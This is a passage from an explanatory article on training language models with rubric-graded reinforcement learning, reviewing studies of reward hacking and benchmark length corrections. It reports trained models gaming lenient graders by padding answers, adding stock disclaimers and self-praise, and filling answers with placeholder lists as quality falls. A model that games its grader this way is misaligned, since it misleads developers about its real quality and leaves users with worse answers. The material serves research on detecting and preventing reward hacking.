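3. A program turns each score into an advantage, A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ, where μ is the group's average score and σ is its standard deviation.
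4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely. A penalty usually keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.
5. The updated model answers the next questions, and the cycle continues, usually for hundreds of rounds.

Only an answer's score relative to the others in its group matters, so a grader that is equally generous to every answer does no harm, but a mistake in grading one answer affects the whole group. Suppose the model writes four answers to the ibuprofen question. Answers A and D name paracetamol but don't mention the kidneys, and answer C gives the blood pressure warning and little else. Answer B is the earlier answer that sends the user to a pharmacist, and a lax grader accepts this as naming an alternative.

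| Answer | Score with a careful grader | Advantage | Score with a lax grader | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +0.93 | 0.90 | +0.27 |
| B | 0.76 | −0.42 | 1.00 | +1.09 |
| C | 0.66 | −1.44 | 0.66 | −1.63 |
| D | 0.90 | +0.93 | 0.90 | +0.27 |

Training discourages answer B with the careful grader but encourages it more than any other answer with the lax one. The two answers that name paracetamol also lose most of their advantage with the lax grader. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, note that correcting a single undeserved credit can reverse an answer's effect on training. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over thousands of questions, but when the grader makes the same mistake every time it sees a certain kind of answer, the model gradually produces more answers of that kind.

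Researchers knew the likely result of training on rubric scores before rubrics became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied training on the scores of a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people prefer. They used a second model's scores as the "true" reward, and these scores rose and then fell as training continued.

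### A cheap grader and a panel that disagreed

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same pattern with rubrics. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, separately on medical and science questions. For each subject, they did one run with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as the grader and one with GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three models graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions, using the same rubrics and giving credit for a criterion only if all three accepted it. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with this panel on about 92% of criteria.

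With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score kept rising almost to the end. The panel's score in medicine rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then stalled and fell to 0.360 by step 450. In science it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and ended at 0.353. The panel's scores therefore supported only the early gains. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the training and panel scores stayed close together throughout.

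Results for the medical runs were similar on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics and used a different grader. The model trained with the cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain with further training but still scored above the original model. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316.

To find out what training was adding at each stage, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. They define the exploitation rate as

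exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

Suppose the grader marks 20 more criteria as met than it did at the last check, and all 20 have equal weight. If all three panel models reject 8 of them, the exploitation rate is 8/20, or 40%. A criterion that two panel models reject and one accepts doesn't count as an error, so the rate probably underestimates exploitation.

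| Subject | Training grader | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the model's apparent gains were undeserved credit. Part of the rise may come from the grader's random errors. The model improves more slowly late in training, so it genuinely meets fewer new criteria, and those errors make up a larger share of the new credits. But random errors can't explain why the panel's score fell. The exploitation rate in medicine also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points with larger models, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

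### How undeserved credit arises

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of undeserved credit from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the grader's explanation with the panel's and described in one sentence what the grader had failed to enforce. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples in this table are invented.

| Failure | Share of cases | Example |
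|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "Names an alternative and mentions the kidneys" is marked as met when the answer does only one of them |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | "Names an alternative" is marked as met when the answer says to ask a pharmacist |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | "Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure" is marked as met when the answer says that painkillers can affect the heart |

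GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each type of error were nearly the same for both models and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria, an obvious way to improve a rubric, would therefore address only about a third of the cases.

Fan and Yoon measured directly how much credit depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for some criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general statements instead, the graders gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. Some deletions may have been incomplete, which would make the graders look worse than they are, but 82.0% and 69.8% are very high rates for answers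 that are supposed to lack the required content.

In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lives. The model wrote only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marked the criterion as met. Training on such verdicts would reward a model even if it never asked the question.

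### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no second grader. This check, the self-internalization gap, compares what the model writes when it can see the rubric with what it would write without it.

For each of 300 questions, the model first writes ten answers with the rubric in its prompt. A program then calculates how probable the model finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

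Δ = average of [ℓ(answer | question) − ℓ(answer | question and rubric)]

Here ℓ is the average logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each word or piece of a word. The gap Δ is normally negative because the rubric makes rubric-guided answers more likely. Suppose the model gives each piece a typical probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.45 without it. Then Δ = ln 0.45 − ln 0.60 = −0.29. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.55, the gap shrinks to −0.09, and what the model writes without the rubric becomes closer to what it would write with it.

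The answers written with the rubric are a good target. Even the untrained model, given the medical rubrics, scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score that training with GPT-4o-mini achieved without them. The gap between answers written with and without the rubric should close if the model is learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but should stop closing or widen again if it is learning tricks that work on the grader.

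This happened in the four runs. With GPT-4o-mini the gap stopped closing partway through training, and with GPT-OSS-120B it kept closing to the end. The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in every run, but any two curves that rise and then level off will be strongly correlated. The timing is better evidence, because in each run the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, while nothing in the training score indicated that training should stop.

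Stopping when the gap was smallest would have had a modest practical benefit. Across three model sizes, it would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for following the training score. The check also can't detect a bad rubric, because a model that has fully absorbed one would show a small gap.

### Better by the rubric, worse overall

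A good grader doesn't solve that last problem either. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model's answers on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions.

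| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the judges thought the new answers contained more errors and more material the user hadn't asked for. This resembles the invented example in which an instruction to be comprehensive improved coverage but lowered overall quality.

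The comparison still depends partly on the choice of criteria, though. The judges' instructions named five dimensions, including conciseness, and called for a lower score for a long list with several errors than for a shorter, accurate answer. The correctness scale counted false claims, so an answer with twice as many claims and the same proportion of errors would lose points. An evaluator who cared more about thoroughness could have written instructions under which the trained model lost by less.

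The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench questions. Judges without a rubric preferred the original on 57% of the questions where both comparisons had a clear winner, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The evidence that training made the model worse is therefore strong for questions like those it trained on, but much less certain for medical questions in general.

Training with a better grader reduced the loss of quality. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Since the rubrics were the same in each pair of runs, the choice of grader seems to account for more than half of the loss, but not all of it.

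### Rubrics that mostly reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the balance of the rubrics. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics by what each asks the grader to check. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail, carried 8.6%. (The remaining 1.1% fit neither group.)

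This imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the six facts that a good answer about ibuprofen contains, but can't list every false, irrelevant or overconfident thing an answer might say. A model that adds a paragraph is therefore more likely to gain points than lose them.

The trained model's behavior fits this explanation. By weight, it met 42.5% of the criteria that call for including something, up from 27.6% before training, while its success at avoiding things fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A model can add the same disclaimer to every medical answer, whatever the question.

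Mahmoud and colleagues also compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, so that hard questions wouldn't distort the result. When the model met more of the criteria that call for specific content, its answers tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated with meeting these criteria (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims rather than from a higher error rate.

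All of this evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Answers became longer, met more of the criteria for including content, and declined in quality during the same training runs. Some other feature of the rubrics or of GRPO could have caused all three changes. Settling this would require training the same model again with more weight on avoiding errors and checking whether quality still falls. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each set-up only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

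### Two curves that separate

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same kind of decline on questions outside the training collection. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on difficult HealthBench questions and had its answers marked by both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs at least 20 times as much.

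Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 points to 44. In science, Claude's score fell more steeply, by more than 21 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

A skeptic might reply that Claude is simply a harsher grader. Yang and colleagues answer that a fixed bias can't produce this pattern. Suppose each grader reports the true quality q plus a constant of its own:

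GPT-4o-mini's score = q + b₁

Claude's score = q + b₂

The difference between the scores is then always b₁ − b₂, so the two curves rise and fall together. If one rises while the other falls, at least one grader's bias must be changing as the model changes.

The argument applies to the direction of the curves, not the size of the gap. A grader that wrongly credits 40% of unmet criteria would report 58% when the true figure is 30%, and 70% when it is 50%. Its error would shrink from 28 points to 20 even though it is equally lenient in both cases, so Yang and colleagues don't interpret the gap's size. But this grader's score still rises whenever quality rises, so its leniency couldn't explain curves that move in opposite directions.

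Claude's bias could have been the one that changed, perhaps becoming stricter as the answers took on a style that it marks down. Yang and colleagues can't rule this out from the curves alone, so they looked at the answers. Late in training, many consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists with little content, and every science answer ran to the length limit. A real decline in quality is therefore by far the likelier explanation.

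### Biases planted on purpose

In ordinary training nobody knows exactly which biases the grader has, and several may operate at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a known bias themselves. In their set-up, called CHERRL, one grader marks the answer against the rubric in the normal way. A second checks only for a chosen feature, such as praise of the answer's own quality. The score used for training is

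training score = ordinary score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The researchers record the two parts separately, so they can see when the model starts earning the bonus and whether its ordinary score falls. They trained Qwen3-4B once for each of four such biases on each of two collections, HealthBench and VerInstruct, the second of which tests whether models follow instructions. In six of the eight runs, the training score kept rising while the ordinary score fell or stalled. The other two runs rewarded features that the model rarely produced in that kind of task, so training had few such answers to reinforce.

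The exploitation began at very different times.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Collection | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings and good wishes | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| A certain format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
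| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good answers and in other answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Self-praise had the lowest ratios, so training for good answers initially discouraged it, and exploitation took longest to appear. Six runs show only a rough pattern, but the biases a model exploits soonest may be those that favor features most strongly associated with good answers.

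The damage showed up on tests scored without the planted bonus. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers to general questions, some of the models that exploited a planted bias lost almost nothing. Wang and colleagues think the judge may share some of the planted biases.

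The bonus of 0.5 is large, given that the researchers counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as success. A real grader's bias toward polish or confident wording probably raises scores by less. The researchers repeated some runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0, and the features still appeared in much the same order. The "clean" grader is also a language model, with unknown biases of its own.

CHERRL can also be used to test detectors, since the researchers know roughly when exploitation began. An AI agent that compared early and late answers found the start in all six runs, at most six steps outside the range the researchers considered correct. Monitors that examined each training step separately missed it in three. A little self-praise in a single answer doesn't look suspicious, and the problem becomes obvious only when answers from step 500 are compared with those from step 50.

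### Stricter graders and more prohibitions

Using a better grader is the simplest fix, and good evidence supports it. In medicine, the exploitation rate was 15–21% with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader and reached 65% with GPT-4o-mini, and overall quality fell less than half as much with GPT-OSS-120B. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, roughly one in five new credits was undeserved, and no grader can enforce a criterion that the rubric lacks. Graders that reason at length before scoring don't remove the risk, because a model trained against them can still learn to write answers that graders score highly but that are no better.

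A short program can check some criteria without a language model, such as whether an answer has exactly three items or stays under 200 words, and confident prose won't affect the result. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed programs where possible and shows the language model only the material it needs to judge the remaining criteria. This can't help much with medical advice, where most criteria concern meaning.

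Adding criteria for things to avoid would address the imbalance in the rubrics. Yang, Guo and colleagues mention an existing method, RIFL, that adds the same list of prohibitions to every rubric, though someone has to write the list. Such a list can only cover failures people have already noticed. Giving these criteria too much weight also creates a new shortcut, because an empty answer satisfies all of them. In the ibuprofen rubric, doubling the weight of the criterion about not stopping the tablets would raise an empty answer's score from 0.31 to 0.47. Mahmoud and colleagues list prohibitions and new weights as future experiments, so their work doesn't show how much either would help.

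### Looking for the loopholes before training

A developer can also try to improve the rubric before the model has a chance to exploit it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that most of the effort should go into telling excellent answers from merely very good ones. Their reasoning starts from a standard result about this kind of training. If training runs to its optimum, then

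new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose β is 0.1 and the original model is equally likely to write an answer that scores 0.5 and one that scores 1.0. The trained model will write the second about 148 times as often (e⁵). Nearly everything it writes will come from the top of the grader's scale. If the grader mixes up two bad answers, the mistake hardly matters, because the trained model will seldom write either one. If the grader gives a flawed answer full marks, the model will write answers like it constantly.

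Ordinary rubrics are worse at comparing strong answers than weak ones. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the questions alone, then checked how often the rubric scores agreed with GPT-4.1's preference between two answers. Agreement was 66.2% for pairs from a weaker model and 40.3% for pairs from a stronger one, with ties counted as failures. Many strong answers met every criterion and so received the same score.

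To sharpen the rubrics, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly took the two highest-scoring answers from a pool, had GPT-4.1 identify what distinguished them, and added that to the rubric. In one medical case, two answers had tied until the new rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Using strong answers from a variety of models raised agreement on the stronger pairs to 47.9%. A model trained with these rubrics scored 0.351 on HealthBench, compared with 0.300 for one trained with the original rubrics. Its quality still declined eventually, though much later in training. The improved rubrics still fail on more than half of the stronger pairs, which leaves a model many flaws to exploit.

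The answers in that pool came from models trying to do well. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead had a language model attack the rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. For instance, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names the capital of France gives full marks to one that says Paris and places it in Asia. If the grader gives the answer full marks and a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric until the answer loses points. The attacks continue for up to seven rounds.

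On nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the revised rubrics picked the better one 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*. The revised rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, so the improvement didn't come from adding many criteria. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing an actual bad answer, which fits the earlier finding that models are poor at spotting faults in a rubric by reading it.

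The benefit carried over to training, though unevenly. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a comparison of chatbot answers that adjusts for length, the smallest model's win rate was 24.3% with the revised rubrics and 18.2% with the direct ones. For the strongest model tested, Qwen3-4B, the rates were 42.4% and 41.7%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues say their evidence that the revised rubrics reduce reward hacking is indirect. They report final results but not how a second grader's score changed during training, so it isn't clear whether the revised rubrics prevent the eventual decline, delay it, or teach the model more along the way.

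### Changing the rubric during training

A shortcut pays off most when the same criterion rewards it at every step. A model that opens every answer with a tidy list of points will satisfy "well organized" on thousands of questions, whatever the list contains. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore remove a random part of each rubric at every training step and score the answers on what is left:

R = (m₁w₁s₁ + … + m_Kw_Ks_K) / (m₁w₁ + … + m_Kw_K)

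The weights w and verdicts s have their usual meanings, K is the number of criteria, and each m is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. At least three criteria are always kept. The method, called Rubric Dropout, scores all answers to a question on the same reduced rubric, because comparing them would otherwise be meaningless. It needs one extra line of code and no extra grading.

A shortcut is still rewarded on average when half of the criteria are dropped. Every answer's expected lead over its group is halved, and step 3 of GRPO rescales the leads. But a lead becomes less reliable, especially if it comes from only a few criteria. Suppose one answer leads by a full point on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten. With half of the criteria gone, both lead by 0.5 on average, but the first leads by either 1 or 0, while the second usually leads by between 0.3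 and 0.7. Training should therefore make steadier progress toward answers that are better in many ways. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this only as an intuition.

The table gives Claude's average score between steps 400 and 600, in percent.

| Model | Subject | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
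| Qwen3-4B | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout never lowered the score and raised it by as much as 7 points, but the gains in medicine are small enough that they could be due to chance. Yang, Guo and colleagues ran the 4B medical model with half of the criteria dropped twice. It scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, and the second score is no better than the score with the full rubric. The 8B model's gains in science are large enough to be more convincing, although they come from single runs.

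Dropout also slows the decline without stopping it. The 8B science model lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peaks were close, at 69.8% and 67.5%. A developer who can check progress with a stronger grader could get most of the benefit by stopping at the peak, so dropout is more useful to someone who can't tell when the peak has passed.

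Many rubrics state the same requirement several times in different words, so a shortcut can survive the removal of one copy. If each of three copies has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the largest gain, in the 4B medical set-up, becomes a loss of about 1 point if the earlier pair of runs is compared instead. The opposite approach, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, scored 27.0 with the 8B medical model, below the full rubric's 28.2. This weighting concentrates the reward on fewer criteria, which may have been the ones the model was learning to exploit.

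Unlike dropout, Fan and Yoon's *MetaRubric* changes the wording of the criteria. A language model rewrites criteria that prove vague during training, for example by changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". A rewrite takes effect only if it brings the grader's marks closer to those of a panel of reference graders on separate answers and a reviewer confirms that the requirement is the same. The weights also shift toward criteria that the model being trained keeps failing. For each criterion, the grader marks whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer contains the required content and whether the evidence supports it, and counts only the lowest of the three marks.

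With Qwen3-4B, MetaRubric's changing rubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, from 72.4% with ordinary GRPO to 78.4%. PubMedQA answers are scored against a key, so a grader's preferences can't have inflated the result. But Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO, reached 76.6% without the changing rubric, and it scored slightly higher than MetaRubric on the difficult HealthBench questions, 13.3 to 13.0.

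Fan and Yoon then retrained the model from scratch on the finished rubric, without revising it further. It scored 9.0 on those HealthBench questions, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO on the original rubric and 8.8 for the untrained model. They suggest that revisions help by targeting the mistakes the model is making at the time. If so, a developer can't keep training on one well-tested rubric indefinitely, although a single run of each kind is thin evidence for this.

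## Correcting scores for length and style

Training on rubric scores tends to make answers longer, and many rubrics, like the one for the ibuprofen question, have no criterion that penalizes length. An evaluator who suspects that length is inflating the scores can adjust them after grading without changing the rubric. But the adjustment is another choice about what to count, and it can change which model ranks first.

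### One model, three win rates

In 2024, many developers used AlpacaEval to compare chatbots. It is an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared the tested model's answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and gave a probability that the tested model's answer was better. The tested model's win rate was the average of these probabilities.

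In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much an instruction about length could change a model's win rate. They asked each model either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information. The table gives win rates in percent, before and after a correction for length.

| Model | Concise | Detailed | Gap | Concise, corrected | Detailed, corrected | Gap, corrected |
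|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 | 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 | 23.2 | 0.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% when it was asked to be concise to 64.3% when it was asked for detail. Claude 2.1, a weaker model, scored higher when asked for detail than GPT-4 Turbo did when asked to be concise. Correcting for length narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range to between 41.9% and 51.6% and put it well ahead of Claude 2.1 again.

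The correction did less for some other models. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the gap between the concise and detailed versions shrank only from 13.8 points to 12.2. Across the models they tested, Dubois and colleagues found that the spread fell from about a quarter of a model's average score to a tenth. Some of the remaining spread may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be better and a very concise one can omit something important.

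### Predicting the result at equal length

The correction uses a regression, a formula fitted to past results, to predict how the judge would have voted if both answers had been equally long:

probability of winning = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(d / σ) + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. The model term represents how good the model is compared with the baseline, and the instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. Because tanh levels off, a very long answer gets little more benefit from its length than a long one does.

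The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each instruction from the results of all models on the leaderboard.
2. For each model separately, find the model term, φ and the instruction effect that best predict the judge's votes.
3. Set d to zero, which removes the length term, and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions.

Suppose a model's term is −0.4, φ is 1, and its answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Without the instruction term, its probability of winning is logistic(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. Setting d to zero lowers the probability to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model seemed better than the baseline only because its answers were longer.

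On the real leaderboard, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places. An open model based on Mistral, with answers averaging 2,616 characters, fell eight places. Open models trained on preference scores lost the most, as one would expect if their developers had been tuning them to AlpacaEval.

Dubois and colleagues compared the corrected ranking with Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correction raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, though a difference of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena votes would already reflect any human preference for long answers, so the closer match suggests that the GPT-4 judge favored length more than people did.

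### When a model has no short answers

The regression estimates the effect of length from variation among a single model's answers. If a model always writes about 1,000 characters more than the baseline, its length term hardly varies, so the data can't separate the effect of length from the model's quality. The predicted result at equal length then describes answers unlike any the model wrote.

The regression would probably correct too little for a model that is always verbose. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so the fitting procedure attributes an advantage to the model first, and to length only if that explains the votes better. A verbose model could therefore keep part of the advantage it gets from length.

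The penalty on φ is meant to counter an attack that cuts GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The judge rejects the fragments, and the raw win rate is 3.7%. But the model now wins with normal-length answers and loses with short ones, so without the penalty the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a win rate of 25.9%. With the penalty, the prediction drops to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

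Evaluators also used two simpler methods. The length-balanced method averages a model's win rate on answers longer than the baseline's with its win rate on shorter ones. If only three of a model's 805 answers are shorter, those three determine half of its score. The length-normalized method divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

| Method | Points gained by truncating answers | Spread across length instructions | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
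|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Regression | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Every correction made the benchmark harder to inflate with long answers, but each also created a way to gain points by cutting answers short.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has its own correction, called style control, which covers formatting as well as length. Its basic ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot a strength θ and sets the probability that people prefer A's answer to B's at logistic(θ_A − θ_B). Style control adds terms for differences in length and in formatting, such as the number of headings, lists and bold passages:

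probability that A wins = logistic(θ_A − θ_B + β₁ × length difference + β₂ × heading difference + …)

Ranking the models by θ alone has the same effect as setting every style difference to zero. The coefficients β are the same for all models, unlike φ in AlpacaEval, so a chatbot that never writes a short answer can still receive a sensible correction based on how length affected votes between other chatbots. But this assumes that an extra paragraph has the same influence whichever model writes it, even though one model may fill it with facts and another with repetition.

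It's also less clear that a preference for longer answers is an error when the voters are human. *MedArena*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, ranks models by clinicians' votes and can control for length and style in the same way. The clinicians significantly preferred longer answers, and the reason they gave most often for their preferences was depth and detail (32% of the time). Removing the effect of length from their votes may therefore remove some of what they wanted. An LLM judge's preference for longer answers is easier to call a bias, because the judge is only a substitute for people and can be compared with them.

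### A fixed price per character

OpenAI uses a simpler rule for HealthBench Professional, its benchmark of clinicians' conversations:

adjusted score = s − c × (length − 2,000)

Here s is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 1, length is the number of characters in the final answer, and c is 0.0000294. On a scale from 0 to 100, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 1.47 points. An answer of 3,000 characters loses 2.94 points, and an answer of 1,000 characters gains 2.94.

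The length penalty per 500 characters is 2.99 points on the original HealthBench, 3.92 on its difficult cases (HealthBench Hard) and 0.20 on another variant, HealthBench Consensus. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes the model's tests and risks, OpenAI explains that longer answers have more chances to meet criteria, and that developers could use length to raise scores without making answers safer or more useful.

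The choice of 2,000 characters doesn't affect the ranking, because changing it would shift every model's score by the same amount. Only c affects comparisons between models. Since c is the same for every model, the rule also works for a model that never writes short answers.

OpenAI's rule penalizes a model for the length of the text the user has to read. AlpacaEval's correction instead estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, so it doesn't penalize a model for always writing three times too much.

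OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and the card for GPT-6 Astra report the raw score, the adjusted score and the average length, so readers can see how much the adjustment changes the score.

| Model | HealthBench, raw | Adjusted | Average length | HealthBench Professional, raw | Adjusted | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 2,904 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 3,616 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 4,222 | 48.0 | 39.6 | 4,863 |
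| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 2,313 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 3,818 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 1,764 | 64.1 | 60.5 | 3,228 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 1,760 | 68.2 | 64.7 | 3,185 |

On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the raw score fell by 6.2 points while the adjusted score barely changed, rising by 0.6. Someone who saw only the raw scores would therefore think that OpenAI's models had become worse at answering health questions. OpenAI considers this benchmark close to the limit of what it can measure in leading models.

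The results on HealthBench Professional are much easier to interpret because GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5 by 17.2 points without the length adjustment and 18.5 points with it. An evaluator can conclude that the newer model does better on that rubric without deciding how much to penalize length.

### A lead that disappeared

KMed-31B, a medical model that the South Korean company NAVER presented in November 2026, shows how much can depend on the adjustment. On HealthBench Hard, with extended reasoning turned off, it scored 41.87, ahead of 38.59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.29 for Claude Opus 5. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. With c = 0.0000784 for this benchmark, the adjustments on the 100-point scale are

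KMed-31B: −100 × 0.0000784 × (4,100 − 2,000) ≈ −16.5

GPT-5.6 Sol: +100 × 0.0000784 × (2,000 − 1,700) ≈ +2.4

The developers' own adjusted scores, based on exact lengths, are 25.25 for KMed-31B and 41.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The adjustment turned KMed-31B's lead of about 3 points over GPT-5.6 Sol into a deficit of about 16. It also moved Claude Opus 5, with 31.97, ahead of KMed-31B.

The adjustment changes the measured effect of NAVER's training too. KMed-31B started from an open Google model, Gemma 4 31B, which scored 22.95 before adjustment and 18.50 after. The gain from training is therefore 18.9 points by the raw score and 6.8 by the adjusted one. The training still seems to have helped, but adjusting for length removes nearly two thirds of the raw gain.

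Anyone who thinks a penalty of 3.92 points per 500 characters is too harsh can calculate the penalty at which two models would tie by dividing the difference in their raw scores by the difference in their response lengths. The penalties below are calculated from NAVER's published scores. NAVER used GPT-5-mini as the grader, and its scores aren't comparable with those in OpenAI's system cards.

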